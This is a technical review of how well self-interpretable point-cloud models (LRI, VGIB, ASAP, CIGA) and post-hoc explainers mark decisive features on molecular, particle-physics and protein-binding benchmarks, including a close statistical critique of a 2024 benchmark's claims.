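VGIB (variational graph information bottleneck) also adds noise, but at a later stage. In *Improving Subgraph Recognition with Variational Graph Information Bottleneck*, Yu, Cao and He (2021) first pass the whole graph through a network to get a representation, or list of numbers, for every node. They then replace each representation with random noise at a learned probability, and the nodes whose representations are mostly kept form the explanation. These representations already include information from neighbours, so a carbon atom may be selected because of the oxygen next to it. Yu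 and colleagues prove that their objective limits how much the selected subgraph can reveal about irrelevant parts of the graph, which they define as parts independent of the label. The theorem doesn't cover spurious cues, because these correlate with the label.

Ranjan, Sanyal and Talukdar (2019) built ASAP (adaptive structure aware pooling) to classify graphs more accurately by shrinking them in stages. Each node forms a cluster with its neighbours, and attention weights set how much each member contributes to the cluster. The network scores the clusters, keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones as the nodes of a smaller graph, and repeats the process. Training adds no noise and no penalty for using information, so nothing discourages attention to irrelevant nodes as long as the predictions are correct. There is therefore less reason than with LRI to expect the attention weights,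 which serve as ASAP's importance scores, to single out decisive features.

CIGA (causality inspired invariant graph learning) is designed to exclude spurious cues. Chen and colleagues assume that spurious correlations, unlike decisive ones, vary between environments, such as different laboratories. One part of the model selects a subgraph and another predicts the label from it. Training rewards correct predictions, and it also rewards selecting subgraphs that are similar within each class and different between classes. If a ring accompanies carbonyl groups in only some laboratories, including it would make the selected subgraphs within a class less alike, so training discourages the model from selecting it.

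Chen and colleagues prove that an optimal solution relies only on the invariant part if, among other conditions, the data follow their causal models and each training environment supplies the same number of examples. The method doesn't need to know which environment a graph came from, but the environments must differ in which features occur together. If the ring accompanies the carbonyl group in every environment, comparing molecules with the same label cannot separate the two. On synthetic graphs with a strong spurious correlation, CIGA classified 63.4% of test graphs correctly, versus 49.6% for standard training and 57.3% for ASAP. Standard training reached 88.7% on shuffled data, where training and test graphs followed the same distribution.

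## Built-in explanations compared with post-hoc explanations of standard models

The theory behind LRI depends on assumptions that often don't hold for real data, so we need experiments to find out how well LRI's built-in explanations mark decisive features. Zhu and colleagues compared ASAP, CIGA, VGIB and the two versions of LRI with eight post-hoc methods applied to standard models.

### Datasets and training runs

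The benchmark used three network architectures, or backbones: EGNN, DGCNN and Point Transformer. For each backbone and dataset, Zhu and colleagues trained ten standard models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the initial weights. They applied the post-hoc methods to all ten models and trained each self-interpretable method from scratch, also with ten seeds.

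The four datasets from Miao and colleagues differ in size and in how much of each input is annotated:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Annotated points | Inputs | Points per input | Annotated points per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynMol | whether a molecule has both a carbonyl group and an unbranched alkane | atoms in the two groups | 8,663 | 21.9 | 6.6 |
| ActsTrack | whether a Z boson decayed into two muons | detector hits from the muons | 3,241 | 109.1 | 22.8 |
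| Tau3Mu | whether a tau particle decayed into three muons | detector hits from the muons | 129,687 | 16.9 | 5.5 |
| PLBind | whether a drug binds tightly to a protein | amino acids near the binding site | 10,891 | 339.8 | 132.2 |

The two physics datasets are used for similar tasks but contain very different amounts of evidence for a network to use. Each muon leaves about eleven hits in ActsTrack but fewer than two in Tau3Mu, which includes only the first layer of detectors.

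Zhu and colleagues ran PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX only on SynMol and ActsTrack because both methods were too slow for the larger datasets. On Tau3Mu, PGM-Explainer needed more than 20 hours per seed and SubgraphX needed more than 72.

On SynMol, ActsTrack and Tau3Mu, the average accuracy of the LRI-Gaussian models was within two percentage points of the standard models' for every backbone. Agreement tends to rise with accuracy, but such small differences are unlikely to explain the gaps in agreement between the methods.

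### Scores in the twelve settings

Four datasets and three backbones make twelve settings. The 2024 preprint gives these averages over ten seeds, as agreement scores for the first three datasets and Precision@20 for PLBind:

| Dataset | Backbone | Best post-hoc method | LRI-Bernoulli | LRI-Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynMol | EGNN | SubgraphX, 86.7 | 92.0 | 97.1 |
| SynMol | DGCNN | GNNLRP, 84.6 | 94.2 | 98.2 |
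| SynMol | Point Transformer | PGExplainer, 87.4 | 90.5 | 93.1 |
| ActsTrack | EGNN | GNNLRP, 86.0 | 81.0 | 92.9 |
| ActsTrack | DGCNN | PGExplainer, 92.6 | 90.7 | 94.2 |
| ActsTrack | Point Transformer | PGExplainer, 88.4 | 86.8 | 91.9 |
| Tau3Mu | EGNN | Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, 77.5 | 77.5 | 80.5 |
| Tau3Mu | DGCNN | GNNLRP, 73.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |
| Tau3Mu | Point Transformer | GradCAM, 80.7 | 78.0 | 79.9 |
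| PLBind | EGNN | GNNLRP, 67.2 | 72.1 | 74.4 |
| PLBind | DGCNN | GNNLRP, 63.3 | 61.8 | 63.2 |
| PLBind | Point Transformer | Gradient×Input, 59.1 | 68.9 | 57.7 |

An LRI method leads in ten settings, and LRI-Gaussian is the leader in nine of them. The lead is widest on SynMol, where LRI-Gaussian beats the best post-hoc method by 6 to 14 points. GradCAM leads on Tau3Mu with Point Transformer by under one point, and GNNLRP leads on PLBind with DGCNN by 0.2 points, far less than the variation between seeds.

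The post-hoc column also overstates how well these methods would do in practice, because identifying the best one requires the annotation. A chemist studying an unannotated property would have to choose a method in advance, and the best choice changes from one setting to the next. GNNLRP scores 84.6 on SynMol with DGCNN but only 50.4, about chance level, with Point Transformer. Zhu and colleagues suspect that its hand-written rules for passing scores back through a network conflict with that architecture.

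LRI-Bernoulli has a weaker record than LRI-Gaussian. Zhu and colleagues write that both versions deliver superior performance "in all settings", but LRI-Bernoulli trails the best post-hoc method in five of the twelve settings, including all three on ActsTrack. Redundant muon hits could explain the ActsTrack results, since protecting every hit from deletion would do little to reduce the training loss.

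Scores from the original LRI paper make the lead on two of the datasets look less secure. On Tau3Mu with DGCNN, Miao and colleagues tested GradGeo, which scores each hit using gradients with respect to its coordinates, and it reached 80.8. Gradient×Input also uses these gradients but scored 68.3 in the later benchmark. LRI-Gaussian scored 81.4 in both papers, but its lead over the best post-hoc method was 0.6 points in the original paper and 8.3 in the later benchmark, apparently because of how the researchers chose and implemented the gradient methods.

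How well LRI-Gaussian performs on PLBind depends on the measure. Miao and colleagues reported the agreement score as well as Precision@20, and LRI-Gaussian's agreement score was between 50 and 54, below GradGeo's with every backbone. LRI-Gaussian places many binding-site amino acids among its top 20 but ranks the others little better than chance. A protein in PLBind has 132 annotated amino acids on average, so the top 20 can contain at most about 15% of them. That may be enough for a chemist looking for a few promising places to start, but it won't be enough to map the binding site.

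### Self-interpretable methods that do poorly

LRI's results don't extend to self-interpretable methods in general. Averaged over the nine settings with agreement scores, LRI-Gaussian scores 90 and LRI-Bernoulli 85, while three other self-interpretable methods, VGIB, ASAP and CIGA, score 75, 69 and 51. These three do little or no better than the post-hoc methods GradCAM, GNNLRP and PGExplainer, which average 74, 71 and 71.

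CIGA averages between 40 and 48 on ActsTrack, slightly below chance. The standard deviations are between 21 and 32, so some CIGA models rank the muon hits well above the other hits and others rank them well below. With EGNN, CIGA still classifies 93.5% of ActsTrack events correctly, although its explanations average 44.0. Zhu and colleagues tuned CIGA extensively and concluded that it doesn't suit point clouds, so its failure may reflect the adaptation more than the causal idea behind it.

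The scores of VGIB and ASAP vary with the backbone. On ActsTrack, VGIB scores 90.3 with DGCNN and 60.3 with EGNN. ASAP scores 89.0 with DGCNN and 64.7 with Point Transformer, but on PLBind it stays at chance with all three backbones. VGIB also uses the information bottleneck, so that principle does not guarantee good explanations either. PointMask, another information-bottleneck method, scored only between 49.6 and 50.7 when Miao and colleagues tested it on ActsTrack. Unlike VGIB and PointMask, LRI-Gaussian perturbs the positions of the input points, which matter in all four tasks, but the benchmark doesn't show whether this is why it succeeds.

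### Why explanations change with the seed

Post-hoc explanations differ even between standard models that are almost equally accurate. On SynMol with DGCNN, the ten models classify 99.4% of molecules correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. The agreement scores of Integrated Gradients on the same models average 64.3, with a standard deviation of 9.1. Integrated Gradients is deterministic, so the spread must come from the models.

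Standard training leaves open which atoms a network uses, so different initial weights can lead one network to recognise a carbonyl group by its oxygen atom and another to rely partly on a fragment that often occurs with the group. A low training error also leaves a network's gradients largely undetermined. Two networks can give the same answer for every realistic molecule and still respond differently when an atom moves slightly, which is what gradients with respect to coordinates measure. The explanation can therefore change without much change in the features that decide the prediction.

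Decisive-induced fidelity applies the fidelity test to the annotated points, so it involves no explanation method, but it also varies between seeds. Across 50 well-trained EGNN models on SynMol, it averaged 61.9 with a standard deviation of 11.0. Some of this variation may come from differences in how the models reacted to molecules with atoms missing.

PGExplainer is far less stable. On SynMol with DGCNN, its scores average 49.6 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 39.8. A spread that large requires many scores near 0 and many near 100, so PGExplainer must rank the decisive atoms almost perfectly for some models and almost in reverse for others.

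Some of this spread may come from PGExplainer, which trains its own mask generator. Zhu and colleagues gave each generator the same seed as the model it explained, so the spread combines randomness from the model and the generator. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) measured the variation due to the explainer alone by running GNNExplainer five times on the same inputs. Its six highest-ranked links changed from run to run, with an average distance of 4.39 between the selections, because GNNExplainer starts from a random mask.

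### Averaging explanations over ten models

If models have different quirks, averaging their explanations should cancel some of them out. Suppose ten models all use a carbonyl group, which gets an importance score of 0.6 in every explanation. Each model also relies on a different irrelevant fragment, which scores 0.9, so each explanation ranks an irrelevant fragment first. Averaging the explanations leaves the carbonyl group at 0.6 and lowers each fragment to 0.09.

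The method fails when models share a mistake. If seven of the ten rely on the same ring with a score of 0.9, the ring averages 0.63 and still outranks the carbonyl group.

Zhu and colleagues applied each post-hoc method to the ten standard models and took a weighted average of the ten scores for every point. They wanted explanations with higher fidelity to count more, and their printed formula makes each weight proportional to

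min{0, Fidelity AUC − 50}.

This formula, which uses "min", would do the opposite. For three explanations with fidelities of 88, 76 and 45, it gives 0, 0 and −5, so only the worst one counts after normalisation. If all three fidelities were above 50, the weights would add up to zero and could not be normalised. Using "max" instead gives 38, 26 and 0, which normalise to weights of 0.59, 0.41 and 0. This must be what Zhu and colleagues meant. They also state that the weights don't depend on the correct labels, although their definition of fidelity counts correct predictions. But the weights do not use the annotation, so a scientist could calculate them for a new problem.

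Averaging helped most where single explanations were least stable. On SynMol, PGExplainer's score rose from 77.9 to 96.2 with EGNN, close to LRI-Gaussian's 97.1, and from 49.6 to 94.7 with DGCNN. On ActsTrack with DGCNN, it reached 95.0, above LRI-Gaussian's 94.2. Across all nine settings with agreement scores, PGExplainer's average rose from 71 to 85, the same as LRI-Bernoulli's.

The typical gain was smaller. Zhu and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.97% on SynMol, but this is an average of relative gains, and PGExplainer's gain with DGCNN alone contributes 91%. The average gain on SynMol was 7.5 points, and the median was 5.2. GNNExplainer with DGCNN got worse, falling from 51.0 to 45.5.

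Averaging also did not remove some consistent errors. On ActsTrack, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients scored between 65 and 69 with little variation between seeds, and averaging added less than one point. Either all ten models depended on the same irrelevant hits, or these gradient methods made the same errors on all ten. Averaging also added almost nothing to the gradient scores on Tau3Mu with DGCNN. The second explanation is plausible for Tau3Mu because GradGeo scored much higher there.

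Zhu and colleagues also averaged several explainers trained with different seeds on one model, to check whether they needed different models. For PGExplainer, this raised the mean score over the six settings on SynMol and ActsTrack by only 0.1 points, whereas averaging over models raised it by 17 points. PGM-Explainer got about 60% of its gain from averaging explainers of one model, so much of its instability came from the explainer. The comparison is rough because it used a single trained model, which may have been unusually easy or hard to explain.

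LRI-Gaussian's advantage mostly disappears when it is compared with the best averaged post-hoc method in each setting. The post-hoc method beats LRI-Gaussian, ties with it or comes within one point of it in eight of the twelve settings. LRI-Gaussian leads by 2.5 to 5.5 points in the other four. This comparison again uses the annotation to choose the post-hoc method. PGExplainer is the best averaged method on SynMol with all three backbones, but it reaches only 63.6 on ActsTrack with EGNN.

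### Is the comparison fair?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that it can be unfair to judge both kinds of method by how well they find decisive features. A post-hoc explanation can score lower because it is faithful, for example when it marks the ring that the model uses. GradCAM's results on ActsTrack with EGNN fit this description, with a Fidelity AUC of 93.6 and an agreement score of 69.4. Zhu and colleagues recommend post-hoc methods for checking existing models.

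The comparison is fairer for a scientist who wants to learn which atoms or hits determine the label and doesn't mind which model is used. The scientist can either train an LRI model or train a standard model and explain it afterwards, and agreement scores measure which option works better. LRI still had an advantage, because it was the only approach in the benchmark designed for point clouds.

The averaged explanations have an advantage of their own because they draw on ten models, while each LRI explanation comes from one. Zhu and colleagues averaged only post-hoc explanations, but built-in ones can also benefit from combining models. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that self-interpretable graph networks trained with different seeds also give inconsistent explanations. They attribute this to redundancy: unnecessary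 parts of the graph stay in an explanation when training puts too little pressure on it to be short, and which parts stay depends on the seed. A simple ensemble reduced the inconsistency.

LRI-Gaussian's scores vary little between seeds, with standard deviations of about one point on SynMol, but its explanations may still differ, since two explanations can both score 80 while missing different hits. Averaging over ten LRI models might therefore do noticeably better than using one on Tau3Mu, where LRI-Gaussian scores around 80 with every backbone.

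Penalizing large explanations more heavily is not an easy remedy, because it can reduce accuracy. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026), Tai, Liu and colleagues varied this penalty in one self-interpretable network, SMGNN, using synthetic graphs. Accuracy stayed around 95% to 97% under weak penalties but fell to 81% under the strongest.

They propose a cheaper correction that needs only one model. The network first scores every link in a graph, then scores the links again after the first scores have weakened the less important ones. Annotated links tend to keep their scores, while some irrelevant links change a great deal because their scores depend on the surrounding links. The correction multiplies each original score m by

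1 − η|m − m′|,

where m′ is the second score and η sets the strength, and replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose a decisive link scores 0.80 and then 0.78, and an irrelevant one scores 0.85 and then 0.45. With η = 1, the corrected scores are 0.78 and 0.51, which puts the decisive link first. The second pass adds about 4% to 6% to the computation. It also complements ensembling, which suggests that the two remove different errors.

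The difference between training ten models and training one is smaller if the count includes tuning runs. Miao and colleagues chose LRI's noise level and penalty weight from six combinations, so repeating that search on a new dataset requires training at least six LRI models to get one explanation. Gradient methods have no such settings to tune.

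## Post-hoc methods applied to self-interpretable models

A built-in explanation of an LRI model and a post-hoc explanation of a standard model differ in both the explanation method and the model being explained, so a gap in agreement between them could come from either. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that held the explanation method fixed and changed the model.

### The experiment and the inference from it

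Six post-hoc methods were each applied to standard, LRI-Bernoulli and LRI-Gaussian models on SynMol and ActsTrack. If LRI models rely more on the decisive features than standard models do, a faithful method should rank those features higher when it explains an LRI model.

On ActsTrack, the built-in explanations of the LRI-Gaussian models had a Fidelity AUC of about 91. The models' accuracy therefore depended heavily on the hits that the explanations ranked highest, and most of those hits came from the muons. This result led Zhu and colleagues to conjecture that the models' sensitive features already matched the decisive ones. To check this, they applied post-hoc methods, which play no part in LRI training, to the same models.

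The evaluation did not include PLBind, which would have been a harder test. The Fidelity AUC of LRI's built-in explanations on PLBind is only 50 to 57, so the models' accuracy depends hardly more on the selected amino acids than on the rest.

The agreement scores, averaged over the three architectures, are:

| Explanation | SynMol, standard | SynMol, LRI-Bernoulli | SynMol, LRI-Gaussian | ActsTrack, standard | ActsTrack, LRI-Bernoulli | ActsTrack, LRI-Gaussian |
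|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNLRP | 72.3 | 71.9 | 74.1 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 76.4 |
| GradCAM | 73.6 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Gradient×Input | 75.2 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 74.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 75.7 | 82.1 | 86.1 | 66.3 | 66.6 | 74.5 |
| GNNExplainer | 45.4 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 62.5 | 63.4 | 50.0 |
| PGExplainer | 71.6 | 77.7 | 42.1 | 71.5 | 87.4 | 85.6 |
| Built-in | – | 92.2 | 96.1 | – | 86.2 | 93.0 |

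Most scores are higher for the LRI models, so Zhu and colleagues consider these models inherently sensitive to the decisive features. They also infer that the models can resist misleading artifacts in the data, and that high-performing self-interpretable methods may be preferable to post-hoc ones.

### How consistent the improvement is

Four of the 24 scores for LRI models are lower than the corresponding standard score, although Zhu and colleagues write that the improvement holds "consistently" and for "any" post-hoc method. Two of the drops are negligible (GNNLRP loses 0.4 points and GradCAM 0.1, both on SynMol with LRI-Bernoulli). The other two are large. On LRI-Gaussian models, PGExplainer loses 29.5 points on SynMol, the biggest change in the table, and GNNExplainer loses 12.5 on ActsTrack.

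GNNExplainer seems to have stopped working on LRI-Gaussian models. It scores within 0.3 points of chance, which is 50, on both datasets with every architecture. A mask that had captured anything about the model, right or wrong, would be unlikely to score that close to chance in all six cases. The table shows a rise from 45.4 to 49.8 on SynMol as an improvement, but this only brings the method from below chance to chance.

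The fall in PGExplainer's score is a bigger problem for the argument. If post-hoc methods show what a model is sensitive to, a score of 42.1 means that LRI-Gaussian models on SynMol tend to rely on the decisive atoms less than on the others. This is hard to accept, because Integrated Gradients scores 86.1 on the same models. The more likely cause is PGExplainer itself, which was already unstable on standard models. But if one explainer can score worse on an LRI model for reasons unrelated to the features the model uses, another can score better for such reasons. Attributing the falls to the explainers and the rises to the models therefore requires an independent reason to trust the explainers whose scores rose.

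Part of the pattern may come from how well each explainer suits each kind of training noise. PGExplainer and GNNExplainer mask points. LRI-Bernoulli models are trained on inputs with missing points, but LRI-Gaussian models are not, so their predictions may be less reliable when points are masked. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients use gradients with respect to the points' coordinates, which LRI-Gaussian perturbs. On ActsTrack, these two methods gain about 8 points on LRI-Gaussian models and only 0.3 on LRI-Bernoulli models, perhaps because training on moved points smooths the coordinate gradients.

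This account doesn't fit every result. PGExplainer gains 14 points on LRI-Gaussian models in ActsTrack, although it uses masks. The coordinate gradients also improve by 6 to 8 points on LRI-Bernoulli models in SynMol, even though those models were trained without moving any atoms.

The six methods also provide fewer than six independent tests. On ActsTrack, the scores of Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients differ by less than 0.1 for all three kinds of model, so their gains are roughly one result. Averaging over the methods doesn't give a clear answer either, because the comparison depends on whether PGExplainer is included. On SynMol, the mean of all six methods is 69.0 for standard models and 68.5 for LRI-Gaussian models. Without PGExplainer, the means are 68.4 and 73.7.

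It is fairer to choose the method with the highest fidelity on the standard models, since this doesn't involve the annotated points. Averaged over the architectures, that method is Integrated Gradients on SynMol (Fidelity AUC 65.5) and GradCAM on ActsTrack (87.8). Integrated Gradients gains 6.4 points on LRI-Bernoulli models and 10.4 on LRI-Gaussian models, while GradCAM gains 3.3 and 3.5. All four gains favour Zhu and colleagues' conclusion, though those on ActsTrack are modest.

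On SynMol, SubgraphX had a fidelity of 75.8, higher than any of the six, and Zhu and colleagues call it the best method for finding sensitive features. They ran it on standard models for both datasets but report no SubgraphX scores for LRI models. "Any post-hoc method" therefore covers only six of their eight methods and excludes SubgraphX, which is the best suited to the test.

### Which changes are larger than chance

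The spreads printed next to these averages greatly overstate their uncertainty. For example, GNNLRP's score of 72.3 for standard models on SynMol has a spread of 9.5, several times larger than its gain, but 9.5 is the sum of the standard deviations for the three architectures (4.0, 3.8 and 1.7).

If each architecture's score comes from ten independent models, the standard error of a difference between two averages is

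√(Σ sₖ²/10 + Σ tₖ²/10) / 3,

where sₖ and tₖ are the standard deviations of the standard and LRI models for architecture k. The gain of 8.2 points for Gradient×Input on ActsTrack with LRI-Gaussian then has a standard error of about 0.6, so it is almost certainly real. GradCAM's gain of 1.6 points on SynMol has a standard error of 1.2 and could easily be chance.

PGExplainer's spreads need more caution because the spreads of the two mask-learning methods on LRI models are probably printed on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the 0.96 printed for LRI-Bernoulli models on SynMol means 96 points, compared with 64.5 for standard models. PGExplainer's gain of 6.1 points on SynMol would then have a standard error of 7.6 and be uninformative, while its fall of 29.5 points on LRI-Gaussian models would be more than five times its standard error. If 0.96 is instead already in points, LRI training removed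 nearly all of PGExplainer's instability on SynMol.

PGExplainer also has the largest gain in the table. Its score on ActsTrack rises from 71.5 to 87.4, a gain of 15.9 points, or 22%. Zhu and colleagues give this gain as 15.9%. Nearly all of it comes from one architecture on which PGExplainer had scored far below chance.

### What else differs between the models

Higher accuracy cannot explain the improvement on SynMol, where both kinds of LRI model are slightly less accurate than the standard models for every architecture tested.

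The architectures differ more than the design suggests. In the method Miao and colleagues describe, an LRI-Gaussian classifier weights links by distance and links each point to about 1.5 times as many neighbours as usual. Both changes could affect an explanation, especially one based on coordinates. A standard model with the same weighted links would have been a better control.

The scores also cover only positive inputs, because nothing is annotated in molecules or collisions labelled negative. Positive inputs make up 18% of SynMol and 39% of ActsTrack, which leaves about 190 events in the ActsTrack test set. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about what LRI models use when they reject a molecule, such as whether they check for both chemical groups.

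Another experiment by Miao and colleagues supports the conclusion without using an explainer. They trained models on ActsTrack events with 10 particle tracks and tested them on more crowded events. On events with 50 tracks, the classification AUC was 86.0 for the standard models, 90.0 for LRI-Bernoulli and 89.9 for LRI-Gaussian. A Z boson's decay contributes only two muon tracks, so the LRI models performed better when nearly all the added tracks were irrelevant. But training with noise may make a network less sensitive to irrelevant inputs in general, so this result is weaker evidence about which hits the models use.

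### The gap between built-in and post-hoc scores

Even where post-hoc scores improve, they usually stay well below the built-in scores for the same models. On LRI-Gaussian models, Integrated Gradients reaches 86.1 on SynMol and 74.5 on ActsTrack, while the built-in explanations reach 96.1 and 93.0. Integrated Gradients misranks more than three times as many pairs as the built-in explanations on both datasets.

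For LRI-Gaussian models, choosing the best post-hoc method for each dataset narrows the gap with the built-in explanation to 10 points on SynMol and 7 on ActsTrack. For LRI-Bernoulli models on ActsTrack, PGExplainer scores 1.2 points higher than the built-in explanation.

The explainers may be too weak to recover what the models use. This must be true of at least some of them, because their scores on the same LRI-Gaussian models range from 42 to 86 on SynMol and from 50 to 86 on ActsTrack. Gradient×Input also has a weakness with coordinates. It multiplies each gradient by the coordinate itself, and Miao and colleagues centred every input at the origin, so a point's score depends partly on its distance from the centre. For example, a muon hit 30 millimetres from the centre along one axis with a gradient of 1.0 would score 30, while an irrelevant hit 120 millimetres out with a gradient of 0.3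 would score 36, although the model is more than three times as sensitive to the muon hit's position.

A flaw of this kind lowers the scores of both standard and LRI models. It could explain much of the gap, but the comparison between models would still hold if the flaw affected both to a similar degree.

The other possibility is that the built-in explanation marks more than the classifier uses. LRI's scores come from the interpreter, not the classifier, although the two may share some parameters. In ActsTrack, clean hits from both muons may help the classifier during training, when noise can obscure either track. Once training is over, one clear track may be enough for a confident prediction. A faithful explanation of the classifier would then mark only half the annotated hits. If the tracks are equally long and every other hit gets the same low score, its agreement score is

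100 × (½ + ½ × ½) = 75.

Integrated Gradients scores 74.5 on these models. The match is probably a coincidence, since it scores 66.3 on standard models and has other weaknesses, but it shows that an 18-point gap can occur without a faulty explainer.

Comparing the fidelity of the built-in and post-hoc explanations of the same LRI model could help to separate these possibilities. If the built-in explanation had higher fidelity, the post-hoc method would have missed features that the model needs. If the post-hoc explanation had higher fidelity despite its lower agreement, the built-in explanation would be the less accurate description of the model. For LRI models, Zhu and colleagues report the fidelity of the built-in explanations but not of the post-hoc ones.

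### Which part of the model the explainers examined

A post-hoc method can explain an LRI model's classifier alone or its interpreter and classifier together. Zhu and colleagues do not specify which they did. They describe the standard models as having the same architecture as the LRI models, which suggests the classifier alone, because a standard model has no interpreter. Elsewhere, they define a self-interpretable model as the combination of both parts. The instructions for their Python package, *XGDL*, on PyPI don't resolve this, because they cover self-interpretable and post-hoc methods separately and include no example of applying one to the other.

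The two options can give different explanations. For LRI-Gaussian, let f be the classifier, F the output of the whole model, rᵥ the clean position of point v and r̃ᵥ = rᵥ + εᵥ its noisy position. The gradient of the whole model is

dF/drᵥ = ∂f/∂r̃ᵥ + Σᵤ (∂f/∂r̃ᵤ)(∂εᵤ/∂rᵥ).

The first term is the classifier's direct response when point v moves. The sum is an indirect effect, because moving v also changes the noise that the interpreter assigns to every point u. An explainer applied to the classifier alone measures only the first term.

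What could go wrong is easier to see with LRI-Bernoulli. Suppose the classifier responds equally to a carbonyl oxygen and an irrelevant carbon atom, with a gradient of 1 for each, and the interpreter keeps the oxygen with probability 0.9 and the carbon with probability 0.5. A deleted atom has no direct effect on the output, so the whole model's direct response, averaged over many noisy passes, is 0.9 to the oxygen and 0.5 to the carbon. A gradient method applied to the whole model would rank the oxygen first, even though the classifier responds equally to both atoms.

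That ranking would be a fair description of the whole model, which does depend more on the oxygen. But it would agree with the annotation because the interpreter's scores already do, so the post-hoc method would partly repeat the built-in explanation instead of checking it.

Explaining the classifier alone avoids this circularity, but the classifier was trained on noisy inputs. An average SynMol molecule has about 15 atoms outside the decisive groups. If LRI-Bernoulli keeps each with probability 0.5, all 15 remain in only one of about 33,000 training passes. A post-hoc method that gives the classifier whole molecules would test it on inputs it has almost never received, and the classifier may respond to irrelevant atoms that the interpreter would normally remove. The post-hoc score could then be low even though the complete model relies mainly on the decisive features.

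## What averages over architectures hide

The agreement scores for post-hoc methods on LRI models are averages over three architectures. EGNN computes with the distances between points, DGCNN was designed to relink points as its internal representation of them changes, and Point Transformer uses attention to weight each point's neighbours. An explainer may work on one architecture and fail on another, so a high score on one can raise the average.

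### Seventy-two comparisons

In a supplement, Zhu and colleagues list the scores for each architecture. Subtracting the standard models' score from the LRI models' score gives these changes in agreement, in points:

| Dataset | Explainer | LRI-Bernoulli, EGNN | LRI-Bernoulli, DGCNN | LRI-Bernoulli, Point Transformer | LRI-Gaussian, EGNN | LRI-Gaussian, DGCNN | LRI-Gaussian, Point Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
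| SynMol | GNNLRP | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +3.6 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| SynMol | GradCAM | −0.8 | −0.8 | +1.2 | +11.2 | −0.6 | −5.9 |
| SynMol | Gradient×Input | +11.8 | +11.1 | +0.8 | +8.0 | +14.3 | +2.5 |
| SynMol | Integrated Gradients | −3.3 | +22.5 | 0.0 | +10.1 | +22.9 | −1.8 |
| SynMol | GNNExplainer | +10.0 | −4.4 | −0.4 | −9.2 | −1.2 | +23.6 |
| SynMol | PGExplainer | +1.0 | +25.3 | −8.1 | −41.4 | +2.3 | −49.4 |
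| ActsTrack | GNNLRP | +2.1 | +2.8 | 0.0 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −0.1 |
| ActsTrack | GradCAM | −0.4 | +5.5 | +5.0 | +12.9 | −8.3 | +5.9 |
| ActsTrack | Gradient×Input | +1.8 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +4.7 | +9.4 | +10.7 |
| ActsTrack | Integrated Gradients | +1.9 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +4.6 | +9.3 | +10.7 |
| ActsTrack | GNNExplainer | −19.2 | +13.2 | +8.8 | −2.0 | −14.3 | −21.3 |
| ActsTrack | PGExplainer | +45.1 | +0.9 | +1.8 | +50.3 | −5.2 | −2.9 |

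Before rounding, 45 of the 72 changes are rises and 27 are falls. The mean change is 2.7 points and the median is 1.5. Scores rise in 11 of the 12 comparisons for Gradient×Input, six for GradCAM and four for GNNExplainer. Zhu and colleagues' averaged table reduces the 72 changes to 24 averages of three changes each. Seven of these averages combine only rises, one combines only falls, and the other 16 include both.

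Many of the changes are small enough to be noise. The standard error of each change comes from the variation between seeds, as for the averages. The supplement gives usable deviations for GNNLRP, GradCAM, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, which cover 48 of the comparisons. Twenty of these changes lie within two standard errors of zero. Among the other 28, there are 23 rises and five falls.

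Only about three of the 48 changes would fall outside that range by chance, so chance cannot explain 23 rises. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients give nearly the same result on ActsTrack, but counting them as one method there still leaves 19 rises and four falls. Agreement therefore tends to be higher on LRI models, though with many exceptions.

### One failed explainer behind the largest gain

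The largest gain that Zhu and colleagues report is 15.9 points, for PGExplainer on ActsTrack with LRI-Bernoulli. This is the mean of +45.1 on EGNN, +0.9 on DGCNN and +1.8 on Point Transformer, so EGNN accounts for 94% of it. On the standard EGNN models, PGExplainer averaged 33.5 and tended to rank the muon hits below the others, though results varied widely between models (standard deviation 23.2). On the LRI-Bernoulli EGNN models, it averaged 78.6.

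The fidelity scores suggest that PGExplainer was at fault, not that those standard models relied on the wrong hits. Its Fidelity AUC on them was 28.2, far below 50, which means that the models usually did better with the hits it had ranked low. PGExplainer had therefore missed much of what they used. GNNLRP had a Fidelity AUC of 93.4 on the same models and an agreement score of 86.0, which means that the models already depended heavily on the muon hits.

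No other explainer's score changed by as much as PGExplainer's, which rose by 45 points. Between the standard and LRI-Bernoulli EGNN models, GNNLRP's score rose by 2.1 points, the two gradient methods' scores rose by less than 2, GradCAM's fell by 0.4, and GNNExplainer's fell by 19.2. PGExplainer's rise is therefore mostly a recovery from its failure on the standard model. Zhu and colleagues note that PGExplainer can fail on models trained with certain seeds, especially EGNN models. Without this comparison, the average change on ActsTrack with LRI-Bernoulli drops from 3.7 points to 1.3.

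With LRI-Gaussian, PGExplainer's average on ActsTrack rises by 14.1 points because its score rises by 50.3 on EGNN, though it falls by 5.2 and 2.9 on the other two architectures. On SynMol, PGExplainer's average falls by 29.5 points because of drops on EGNN and Point Transformer. Its score on Point Transformer had been stable, with a mean of 87.4 and a standard deviation of 2.7, but drops to 38.0.

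### Effects that depend on the architecture

The effect of LRI training depends on both the explainer and the architecture. For example, LRI-Gaussian training changes GradCAM's score on ActsTrack by +12.9 with EGNN, −8.3 with DGCNN and +5.9 with Point Transformer. Each change is more than four standard errors from zero, so none is likely to be noise. The average change of +3.5 understates both gains and hides the drop with DGCNN.

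GNNLRP performs at chance level on Point Transformer, scoring between 50.1 and 50.5 for both datasets and all three kinds of model. Its average of 72.3 on standard SynMol models therefore combines two scores above 80 with one at chance level. Averaging can also hide part of an improvement. On ActsTrack with LRI-Gaussian, GNNLRP gains an average of 3.4 points across EGNN and DGCNN, but including Point Transformer lowers the average gain to 2.2.

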